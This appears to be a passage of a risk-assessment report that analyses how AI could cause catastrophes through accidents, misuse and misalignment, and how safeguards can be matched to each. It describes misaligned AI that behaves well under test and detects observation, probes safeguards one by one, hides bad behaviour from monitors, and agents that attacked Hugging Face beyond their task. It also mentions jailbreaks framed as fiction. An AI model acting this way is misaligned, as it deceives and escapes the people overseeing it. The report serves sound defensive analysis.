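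A malfunction might also trigger a catastrophe, even without misalignment. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have so much access and capability that one failure could lead to a loss of control. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove the danger completely. A malfunction seems less likely than misalignment to cause extinction, because a malfunctioning system would have no goal that required pursuing people who had fled to an island.

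### The deliberate routes

A group or a state could also use AI to kill on purpose:

1. It decides that mass death would serve its purpose.
2. It obtains a capable AI that will help, by training one, stealing one or removing the safeguards from one that anybody can download.
3. The AI supplies expertise that the group lacks.
4. People or robots acquire the materials and make the weapon without anyone stopping them.
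5. The group uses the weapon, and the harm spreads faster than others can contain it.
6. If the aim is extinction, someone or something hunts down the survivors.

AI's role is clearest in step 3, although the 2025 laboratory trial found little benefit for beginners. Step 4 depends much more on the physical world. The RAND report, as quoted in the Existential Risk Observatory's reply, describes it as plausible that various human groups could attack with a novel pathogen. Going from such an attack to step 6 is much harder. Almost any state would stop once its own people started to die, and a small group might not live long enough to finish. AI could change this if it could continue the killing without the attackers.

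A group that wants to rule permanently needs most people alive, so its route is different:

1. A government, company or faction controls AI far stronger than anyone else's.
2. The AI does the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the rulers no longer depend on their cooperation.
3. The rulers defeat their rivals or frighten them into submission.
4. AI surveillance finds opponents before they can organise, and the system continues after the founders die.

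A global dictatorship could be established without mass killing. Past dictatorships ended because a ruler died, soldiers refused to fire on crowds or a foreign army won a war. A worldwide regime with obedient machines might face none of these threats. Nobody can verify that such a regime would be permanent, since it could seem secure for a century and fail in the next. Assessors should therefore call it "potentially permanent" and state which ways of ending it no longer exist.

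Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a route to catastrophe in which surveillance that society needs, because rogue groups might use dangerous AI, expands far beyond its purpose. It also considers three ways AI might raise the risks of war: it might make the future look like an all-or-nothing contest between great powers, produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or introduce automated systems whose miscalculations undermine nuclear deterrence. In the last case, two governments could fight a nuclear war that neither wanted.

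A catastrophe can also have both deliberate and unintended causes. Suppose a general builds a powerful AI to conquer a neighbouring country, and the AI escapes his control and kills people on both sides. If the conquest itself was a crime, the case counts mainly as malicious misuse, because the general intended serious harm. It should also be recorded as misalignment, because disarming him would not have been enough to stop the AI.

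### Do accidents dominate at the top?

Some people argue that the worst harms are much more likely to be accidents, because the more severe a harm is, the fewer people want to cause it, and accidents can happen without anyone wanting them. Many criminals want money and some terrorists want thousands of deaths, but hardly anyone wants to kill all of humanity, including themselves and their families.

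The premise is mostly right. But when a tool is cheap and powerful enough, a handful of people may be too many. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 person in 100 million would kill everyone if they could:

8 billion ÷ 100 million = 80 people

If only 1 person in a million had the means, the chance that at least one of these 80 people had them would be less than 1 in 10,000. If AI gave the means to 1 person in 100, the chance would be about 55%. The small number of such people therefore offers good protection only while few people have the means.

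Some groups seek mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, was preparing for the end of the world, and al-Qaeda worked on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001. Neither managed to make the biological weapons it wanted, but a very capable AI might enable a similar group to succeed.

A bigger flaw in the argument is that attackers do not have to want extinction to cause something close to it. The NotPetya malware, planted in Ukrainian software, damaged companies around the world. A contagious disease could even more easily spread further than its makers intended. In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, released a virus to get rid of the rabbits on his estate. Within about two years it had killed roughly 90% of the wild rabbits in France and reached neighbouring countries.

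If a group released a human disease to kill thousands of people in one city and it killed 800 million, this would still be malicious misuse, because the group intended serious harm. The risk depends on how many people would start such an attack, including those who want far fewer deaths than it would cause.

The rabbits also illustrate RAND's point about survivors, since some resisted the virus and the species recovered. Extinction usually requires something that keeps harming the survivors after the first disaster. An ordinary AI mistake would not do that and a human attacker probably could not, but a misaligned AI might. This is the best reason to think that accidents account for most of the risk in the last row of the table. It does not apply to a million deaths, or even to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, because an attack that spread too far would be enough to cause them.

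### The sceptics' case

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against fears of an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing, but they are concerned with its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They argue that an AI gains power only if people give it access or fail to protect what they have. They would focus on preventing this, because they doubt that anyone can guarantee an AI's goals.

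People already know many ways to limit a machine's power, such as giving it only the access a task needs, monitoring it, or installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it passes a fixed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, who are much less likely to be hopelessly outmatched than people without it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading someone to act against their own interests.

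They think that the paperclip story leaves out how organisations adopt technology. A company would test a system on small jobs long before trusting it with the world's factories. If it sent a robot to fetch some paperclips as fast as possible and the robot stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it. Later essays about deceptive AI, which behaves well until it has enough power, do not change their view. They call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can use AI to look for it and inspect the system's internals.

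Catastrophic misalignment has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation will not reveal whether a war is coming.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the break-ins of 2026 were "totally preventable" and that the companies had designed their test environments badly. In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that current AI is not intelligent enough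 to control humanity and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if AI becomes superintelligent and hostile, nobody has convincingly explained how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every person. RAND's analysis supports his view that killing everyone would be hard, although RAND could not rule out two ways it might happen.

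### What 2026 did to the sceptics' case

The Hugging Face break-in tested the idea that organisations remove badly behaved systems early. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and restarted the tests after one of them, far from the prompt shutdown assumed in the robot example. However, the damage was limited, the company later admitted its errors, and nobody had put these agents in charge of anything vital.

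LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The published records contradict this, since many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. His point about the poor barriers is stronger, but the people responsible can still fail to prevent a preventable disaster.

AI has also improved faster than many sceptics expected. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, also cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that AI probably causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. He concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will advance,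 but do not refute the general direction.

Proving theorems is still very different from controlling power stations, so the distinction between ability and power still holds after these results. But the assumption that society will have decades to adapt has weakened. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but does not expect a single laboratory milestone to change everything at once. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

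Deliberate attacks are harder for the sceptics to answer because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They propose resilience, meaning that society should get better at withstanding attacks from any source. They compare this to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites and software companies responded with better patches and testing instead of restricting computers.

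That precedent applies to harms that leave time to learn from them. It is less reassuring about a disease that kills a tenth of humanity on its first release, although the two also recommend measures that would help before a release, such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material. Their original essay excludes military AI, so its argument does not cover the danger of an AI-driven war or of a regime that uses AI to rule by force.

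The sceptics have good grounds for doubting that anything like the systems of late 2026 could suddenly take over, but weaker grounds for ruling out a sudden takeover once AI can do most of its own research. Their case is strongest against the claim that extinction would follow almost automatically from superintelligence, because extinction would still require every step in the chain to succeed.

### One decisive event or many smaller harms

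Most of these routes end in a single crisis. Ord writes that an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, and rules out any combination of events that is merely "bad in sum". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

In a hypothetical country, AI-made forgeries have made people distrust official messages, frequent cyberattacks have used up the repair budget, and automation has left many people without work. Then a fault in an AI system cuts off the electricity. Ten years earlier, engineers would have restored it within a week while people followed the government's instructions. Now many people think the instructions are fake, the spare equipment is gone, and the banks fail before the power returns. An investigator who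 looked only for the cause of the blackout would miss most of what went wrong, because the earlier harms had left the country less able to cope with it.

If present harms such as surveillance and discrimination can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, work to reduce them also reduces existential risk. This could connect researchers who study those harms with researchers who study extinction, two groups that often disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor also care most about slow, widespread harms, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they doubt that these would become existential. Their doubt is reasonable, because countries have recovered from war, famine and the collapse of their governments, often with help from abroad. An accumulative catastrophe would have to weaken nearly every country at once and keep them all from rebuilding.

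It would also be hard to see in the records. An assessor who graded each forgery, theft and blackout separately might enter a long list of 2s and 3s, none of which would trigger an alarm. Grouping harms by cause would help only partly, because these harms have different causes and share only what they damage. Assessors would also need evidence from the institutions themselves, such as how long a power company takes to repair a fault compared with five years ago, and how many people believe an emergency warning.

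## How to estimate the likelihood of each kind of harm

Accidents and attacks need different models. If a water company lets an AI agent control its chlorine levels, past sensor failures are a fair guide to future ones. Past break-ins are a much poorer guide to future break-ins, because intruders change their plans when they are noticed.

### Two models of expected loss

Expected loss is the average loss per year over a very long run of years. For accidents, the calculation is:

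expected loss = exposure × failure rate × loss per failure

Exposure is the number of chances a system has to go wrong, such as the miles a car drives or the doses a pump delivers. The failure rate is the chance of a failure each time. For attacks, the calculation starts from people instead:

expected loss = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose a bank lets AI agents send its payments. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The agents send 200 million payments a year. One in 50,000 goes to the wrong account, and each of these errors costs the bank $500:

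200 million × 1/50,000 × $500 = $2 million a year

There are also 2,000 people who have the skill to hijack the agents and steal a very large sum. In any year, 1 in 20 of them tries. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a success costs the bank $400 million:

2,000 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 × $400 million = $40 million a year

The bank makes 4,000 payment errors a year and suffers a big theft about once a decade, yet the thefts cost it 20 times as much in the long run. The bank could easily miss this in its own accounts, because the chance of five years without a theft is about 61%. A manager who looked back over five such years would see 20,000 payment errors and no thefts, and might well spend the whole safety budget on preventing payment errors.

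A rare, large loss can also be an accident. If a bad software update made every agent pay every bill twice, the bank might lose $2 billion before anyone stopped it. Even if that happened only once in 200 years, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, five times the cost of the everyday errors. The accident model therefore needs a separate line for common-mode failures, in which many copies fail together, because the ordinary error rate can't be used to estimate them.

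### Estimating a failure rate

Failure rates are easiest to estimate when failures are common. For a dangerous failure that has never happened, statisticians use a rule of thumb: after a number of trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by that number. If the chlorine agent has set 30,000 doses without a dangerous error, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000:

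3 ÷ 30,000 = 1/10,000

An agent that sets a dose every minute would set more than 500,000 a year, and at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 50 of them would be dangerous. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the system stays the same. The last assumption is a particular problem with AI because a developer may replace a model several times a year. Each new model may fail in situations that the old one handled well, so part of the record goes out of date.

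Misalignment fits the accident model badly, even though no person wants the harm. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned AI as an adversary, and an adversary may behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Three million trials without a failure are good evidence about a system that makes random errors, but much weaker evidence about one that can detect when people are observing it.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

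Attackers choose their targets. Suppose the bank has 100 computers that can release money. On 99 of them, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, but the bank forgot to update the last one, where one attempt in 20 would succeed. For an attempt on a computer picked at random, the chance of success is:

(99 × 1/1,000 + 1/20) ÷ 100 ≈ 1 in 670

An attacker who finds the neglected computer has a 1 in 20 chance of success, more than 30 times the average. An assessor who uses the average assumes that the attacker doesn't look for a weak target before trying.

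The factors in the attack estimate also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a new AI model makes break-ins easier, so that each attempt is twice as likely to succeed. More of the people with the skill to break in will then try, and the AI model will also give that skill to some people who lacked it. If all three factors double, the expected loss rises eightfold, from $40 million to $320 million a year, with no change at the bank. Accidental payment errors don't become more frequent in this way because someone discovers that they are profitable.

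The estimate for each factor comes from a different source. Police and security companies can give a rough idea of how many capable groups there are. The bank can pay experts to attack its systems and count how often they succeed, although hired experts usually have only a few weeks, while real thieves can take as long as they like. The chance that a capable person will try is the hardest to estimate because it depends on motives, which people planning crimes don't disclose in surveys.

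Small uncertainties in the factors multiply into a large one. If the number of actors, the chance that each tries and the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The expected loss from theft would then be between about $1.5 million and $1.1 billion a year. The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true range is probably narrower, but at the bottom of the range the theft would matter less than the stray payments. An assessor should record the range along with the central figure.

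### What incident records can show

Counts of past cases are the most obvious evidence on whether AI causes more accidents or more deliberate harm, but they disagree. CSET's early coding in the AI Incident Database covers 100 cases, most of them from before the release of ChatGPT. It classifies 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Most did little damage. The coders rated the harm as negligible in 46 cases and severe in 6, and at least 15 were near misses.

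Newer records contain far more deliberate harm. MIT's tracker held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). The largest category was malicious actors, with 567 incidents (38%), followed by failures and limitations of AI systems, with 314 (21%). This fits the tracker's data for 2021 to 2025, in which the share of incidents classed as intentional rose every year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

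The two counts do not form a single trend from 4% deliberate to 38%, because they use different criteria. CSET's coders asked whether the system had behaved as the people responsible for it expected. MIT's groups are based on the type of risk, and its group for malicious actors excludes some intentional harm, such as that caused by a company knowingly using a discriminatory model.

The rise within MIT's own data is more consistent, and generative AI is a plausible cause because it made fake voices and pictures cheap to produce. But changes in reporting could account for much of the same pattern. Suppose AI causes 1,000 accidents and 1,000 attacks every year. In the first year, the press reports 5% of each, so the database gains 50 accidents and 50 attacks. Five years later, editors have become interested in deepfakes, and the press reports 15% of the attacks but still 5% of the accidents.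 The database now gains 50 accidents and 150 attacks, so the intentional share of new entries has risen from 50% to 75% even though the actual numbers of accidents and attacks haven't changed.

Incident records probably overstate the share of harm that comes from malicious misuse, because scams make news while firms can fix accidents quietly. Some accidents also go unrecorded because nobody realises that an AI was involved. But the records can undercount malicious misuse too, since the most skilful attackers leave no sign of an attack. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that reporting is voluntary and that the trends in its data are only indicative.

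A falling share, such as the tracker's for systems that lack capability or robustness, can also occur when the number of incidents is rising. If such incidents rose from 100 to 150 a year while the total rose from 200 to 600, their share would fall from 50% to 25%. None of these counts includes how many people used AI, or for how many tasks, and both would be needed to calculate a failure rate from the 314 failures.

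The records are weakest on the harms that matter most. Giudici and colleagues report that the tracker's software graded direct financial harm at level 1 in 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, and at level 5 in only 10. Even 10 looks like too many, because level 5 on the Delphi scale begins at $100 billion and no AI incident is known to have cost that much. Either the tracker's top level starts lower or the software made mistakes. There is no record of catastrophes to count, so estimates of their likelihood have to come from people's judgement.

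### What the Delphi experts estimated

The largest recent collection of such judgements is the Delphi study that produced the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, most of them from universities and other research organisations, and questioned them from September to November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymised reasons, and could change their own answers. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds.

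Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels for each risk they knew about. For example, an expert might put 10 points on negligible harm over the next five years, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. Experts skipped the risks they didn't know about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

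They also answered for two possible futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies kept up their existing practices but added no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies made cost-effective efforts against those risks. The table gives the average chance of level 5 harm by 2030 for some of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
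|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Above 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

The last row is a range inferred from the general results that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more with mitigations and that robustness was not among the five that stayed above 10%. The experts may therefore have thought that, with mitigations, a catastrophe from unreliable AI was almost as likely as one from misaligned AI. Without mitigations, misalignment's 17% is well above the minimum for robustness, but the true gap could be small.

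The fall from 21.0% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks suggests that the experts thought ordinary precautions would prevent nearly half the danger. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts high can fall further, and that their description of mitigations was so short that experts may have had different policies in mind.

### What counts as level 5

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the results as a one-in-five chance that, by 2030, AI would either acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". This is easy to misread because a million deaths is only one way to reach level 5. Losses of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy would also qualify, even if nobody died.

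The financial threshold for level 5 is not very high for a whole category of harm over five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of this, and it is unclear how many experts added up losses over the period. But an expert who did, and who expected AI to account for much of the world's fraud, could have given level 5 a high probability without expecting anybody to die.

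Nor can anyone add the figures together. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10% chance of level 5 harm under business as usual, and 18 times 10% is 180%, which is not a probability. If the risks were independent, each with a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks are not independent, however. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so one engineered disease could count under both that heading and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between companies could make nearly all the risks worse at once. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would equal the highest single figure, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and their answers are consistent with almost any figure from there upwards.

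When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might be present in everything that could go wrong without adding much danger. The objection is fair because the study has no baseline to show how much of the harm would happen without AI. A bank robbery in 2030, for example, will probably involve AI in the way that a robbery today involves a mobile phone.

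### Forecasts with stricter definitions

Forecasting tournaments use narrower questions and produce much lower estimates. The 2022 tournament in which participants underestimated AI's progress in mathematics also included questions about disasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two.

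According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuading each other, but their estimates remained almost as far apart as they were at the start.

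Neither group's track record shows whose estimates to trust. Nobody has tested superforecasters on questions that take 80 years to resolve. They were also badly wrong about how fast AI would improve, and their estimates depend on that speed. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction. The experts knew more about AI, but people who choose to study a danger are often the ones most worried about it to begin with.

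A newer survey separates the speed of progress from the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Under slow progress, AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030. Under rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause a catastrophe on the 10% definition:

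| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold over the longer periods, and more than twelvefold by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because society would have less time to adapt. Some of the optimists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before one killed a tenth of humanity. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI's results in mathematics since then make the slow-progress column look less relevant, though machines are still far worse than the best people at physical work.

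The same forecasters also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave only 35%. Both expert groups thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2031. Combining the two answers gives a rough estimate for the next five years:

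experts: 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 18%

These figures seem inconsistent with the Delphi study. Its experts gave a higher chance, 21.0%, to a level 5 harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though level 5 is far more severe than 50 deaths. The difference is partly because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about one event, whereas the Delphi experts judged a whole category and could count damage to democracy or civil rights as well as deaths and financial losses.

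Some of the remaining difference arises because the Delphi study reports means and the forecasting surveys report medians. Suppose that two experts out of ten put the chance of disaster at 80% and the other eight put it at 1%. The mean is about 17%, but the median is 1%. Opinions about AI are skewed in the same way. In 2023, AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years had a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, so the median might have been well below the published figure.

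An assessor who needs a number for a global catastrophe could reasonably start from the table of slow and rapid progress, because it is recent and its definition is clear. The plausible range for the rest of the century is about 2% to more than 10%. That is too wide for fine comparisons, but even a 2% chance of 800 million deaths means 16 million expected deaths, more than any plausible number of crashes and deleted databases could cause.

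These forecasts combine every source of harm, so they don't show how much of the 2% or the 10% comes from accidents, misuse or misalignment.

### Are mistakes less dangerous than misuse and misalignment?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank mistakes well below misuse and misalignment as a cause of severe harm because a mistake involves no adversary, so they left mistakes out of their safety plan.

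Some arithmetic shows how much difference an adversary can make. Suppose that four independent safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, and that each stops 99% of errors. The chance that a random error gets past all four is:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million

Suppose four safeguards each fail independently about once in 100 times, and a disaster happens only if all four fail at once. Even if AI agents made a million dangerous errors a year, the chance of a disaster in any year would be only about 1%. But an attacker who can try each safeguard separately without being caught needs only about 100 attempts at each, or 400 in all. A misaligned system trying to get past the safeguards could do the same.

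The argument depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If a shared fault switched off all four for 1 error in 10,000, a million errors a year would lead to 100 disasters, though people would presumably shut the agents down after the first. The argument also depends on people keeping unreliable systems away from decisions where one error could kill millions, which they have not always done. In September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American nuclear missiles. The system was simple automation, and no adversary was involved. The last safeguard was the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such.

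Other historical evidence for the ranking is mixed. War has killed far more people than any industrial accident. But the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961, and most historians do not think that China's leaders set out to starve them. Shah and colleagues would not call a similar AI disaster a mistake, because a policy that went wrong over three years would be too slow for their definition. It might count as a structural risk instead. They also define what an AI "knows" very broadly, which moves many cases from mistakes to misalignment. The ranking is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, partly because so few cases still count as mistakes, the lowest-ranked category.

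The surveys do not clearly support it either. With mitigations, the Delphi experts gave lack of capability or robustness a chance between 5% and 10%, compared with 9% for misalignment and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, which is a modest difference at best. But DeepMind means harm that significantly damages humanity, whereas unreliable AI could reach the Delphi study's level 5 by losing enough money.

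For smaller disasters, the evidence points against the ranking. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often chose cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They chose deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, about as often as transport accidents. Failures of ordinary automation show a similar pattern at level 4, where the CrowdStrike update and the NotPetya malware both cost billions of dollars.

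The case for DeepMind's ranking gets stronger as the harm gets larger. It is strongest for extinction, because an error is not aimed at killing the remaining survivors. The ranking is also plausible for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, provided that nobody gives an unreliable system control of something like nuclear weapons. A hospital or power company would be wrong to use the ranking to plan for 100 deaths, because a simple fault may be as likely as an attack to cause harm of that size.

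## How to match safeguards to the source and severity of harm

The source of a harm narrows the choice of safeguards, and its severity determines how early they must be in place. After a limited failure, such as a burnt-out pump, people can investigate and learn from what happened. Safeguards against a disaster that no one would survive must be in place beforehand.

### Against malicious misuse

Shah and colleagues want several layers of protection between an attacker and a dangerous ability, since a determined person may get past any one of them.

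Vetted access means a developer offers a given ability only to users it has checked, such as an established security company. The protection depends on how good the checks are, and a thief who steals a vetted customer's password gets the same access. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Attackers try to get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, for example by presenting an attack on a power station as a scene in a novel.

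Monitoring is meant to catch the attackers who get that far. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, screens each session, and the developer can then block the reply or close the account. The difficulty is that attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier flags 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million sessions, it flags:

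malicious: 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about 1 flag in 1,000 points to an attacker. A developer that closed every flagged account would lose about 1,000 honest users for each attacker it removed, so a milder response to a first flag makes more sense.

None of these safeguards help if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing. Shah and colleagues therefore want very few people to be able to access the weights on their own. Other staff would train and test the model through software that doesn't let them copy it.

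Stronger defences in society protect people whichever model an attacker uses. For example, AI can be used to find and patch flaws in power stations before attackers exploit them. Such defences are the only layer of protection that still works after another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards.

Developers test the layers of safeguards by asking a "red team" to attack them. A real attacker may spend far more time than the red team can, so Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also prefer a team that did not build the safeguards, because it is less likely to share the builders' blind spots.

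### Against accidents

Someone who means no harm isn't trying to get around safeguards, so simple measures can work well. For mistakes by AI systems, Shah and colleagues list four measures: making systems more capable, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that check actions, and deploying in stages. Testing, limited permissions and the ability to undo actions are also useful.

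Testing finds the faults that occur often if the tests include the odd conditions of real use, such as a broken sensor or a half-finished form. Limited permissions reduce the damage from the faults that remain. For example, an agent that updates a website needs permission to change the site, but not to delete the backups.

A shield is a separate check on an action before it takes effect. It can be as simple as a rule that blocks any command to delete more than 100 records. A rule like this is often better than a second AI model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Dragan and colleagues also recommend that a person check consequential actions. This works only if few actions need approval, because someone who has to approve 500 a day will soon stop reading them.

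Staged deployment means releasing a new version to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, the update might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

Designers can make some of an agent's actions reversible by planning ahead. They can keep deleted files for 30 days in a store that the agent cannot empty, and hold a payment for an hour before it leaves the bank. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read or a medicine that a patient has swallowed. Designers should sort an agent's possible actions by whether someone could reverse them, and save the strictest checks for the irreversible ones.

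### Against misalignment

The first defence is training, in which people reward the behaviour they want. They can do this only if they can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as AI systems become more skilled than the people judging them. Shah and colleagues therefore propose using AI to help judge, for example by having one system point out flaws in another's answer.

The second defence is designed for cases where the training has failed. Developers limit the AI's access and use a monitor to watch what it does, as a company might with an employee it does not trust. When the monitor cannot determine whether an action is safe, it should block the action or refer it to a person. Developers also have to be careful about training a model on the monitor's alarms, since the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

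### Safeguards that overlap and safeguards that conflict

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how much each safeguard helps against each source.

| Safeguard | Malicious misuse | Accident | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | A lot | A little, if it includes training | Hardly at all |
| Refusal training | Some, until a jailbreak works | A little | A little |
| Limited permissions | A lot, if someone hijacks the agent | A lot | A lot |
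| Monitoring | A lot | Some | A lot, unless the system hides what it does |
| Staged deployment | A little | A lot | Some |
| Ability to undo | Some, but not for stolen data | A lot | Some, if the agent cannot reach the backups |

Limiting an AI agent's permissions is the best first safeguard when nobody is sure where a harm will come from, because it reduces what the agent can do if it is hijacked, faulty or disobedient.

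Safeguards against accidents can also increase exposure to attacks. Extra backups protect against accidental deletion but give a thief more places to steal from. Staged deployment limits the harm from a bad update, but when the update repairs a security flaw, the customers who receive it last stay vulnerable for longer.

Monitoring for misuse conflicts with privacy. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. For customers that can't let an outside company store their data, Anthropic is preparing a version that runs the automatic checks on data kept in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

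The sharpest conflict is over open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model's weights. Outside researchers can then study the model and may find faults that the developer missed. Defenders can use it too, for example to check old software that rarely gets a security review. But the developer can no longer control who uses the model, monitor them or recall the copies. Open release therefore helps people find accidental faults but removes most of the safeguards against malicious misuse. Even after someone finds a fault, it will remain in every copy whose owner does not update it.

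### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for computer security and biology. When the safeguards flag a question, an older and less capable Claude model usually answers it. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

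The two versions show that a developer can offer a dangerous ability to some users and withhold it from others without building two models. They do not show that the safeguards on the public version will hold. Within about three weeks of the first Fable model's release in June, a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls, and customers lost access for a time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each was independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be:

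1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred of them should attract attention. Someone therefore needs to back up the classifier by noticing repeated failures and closing the account.

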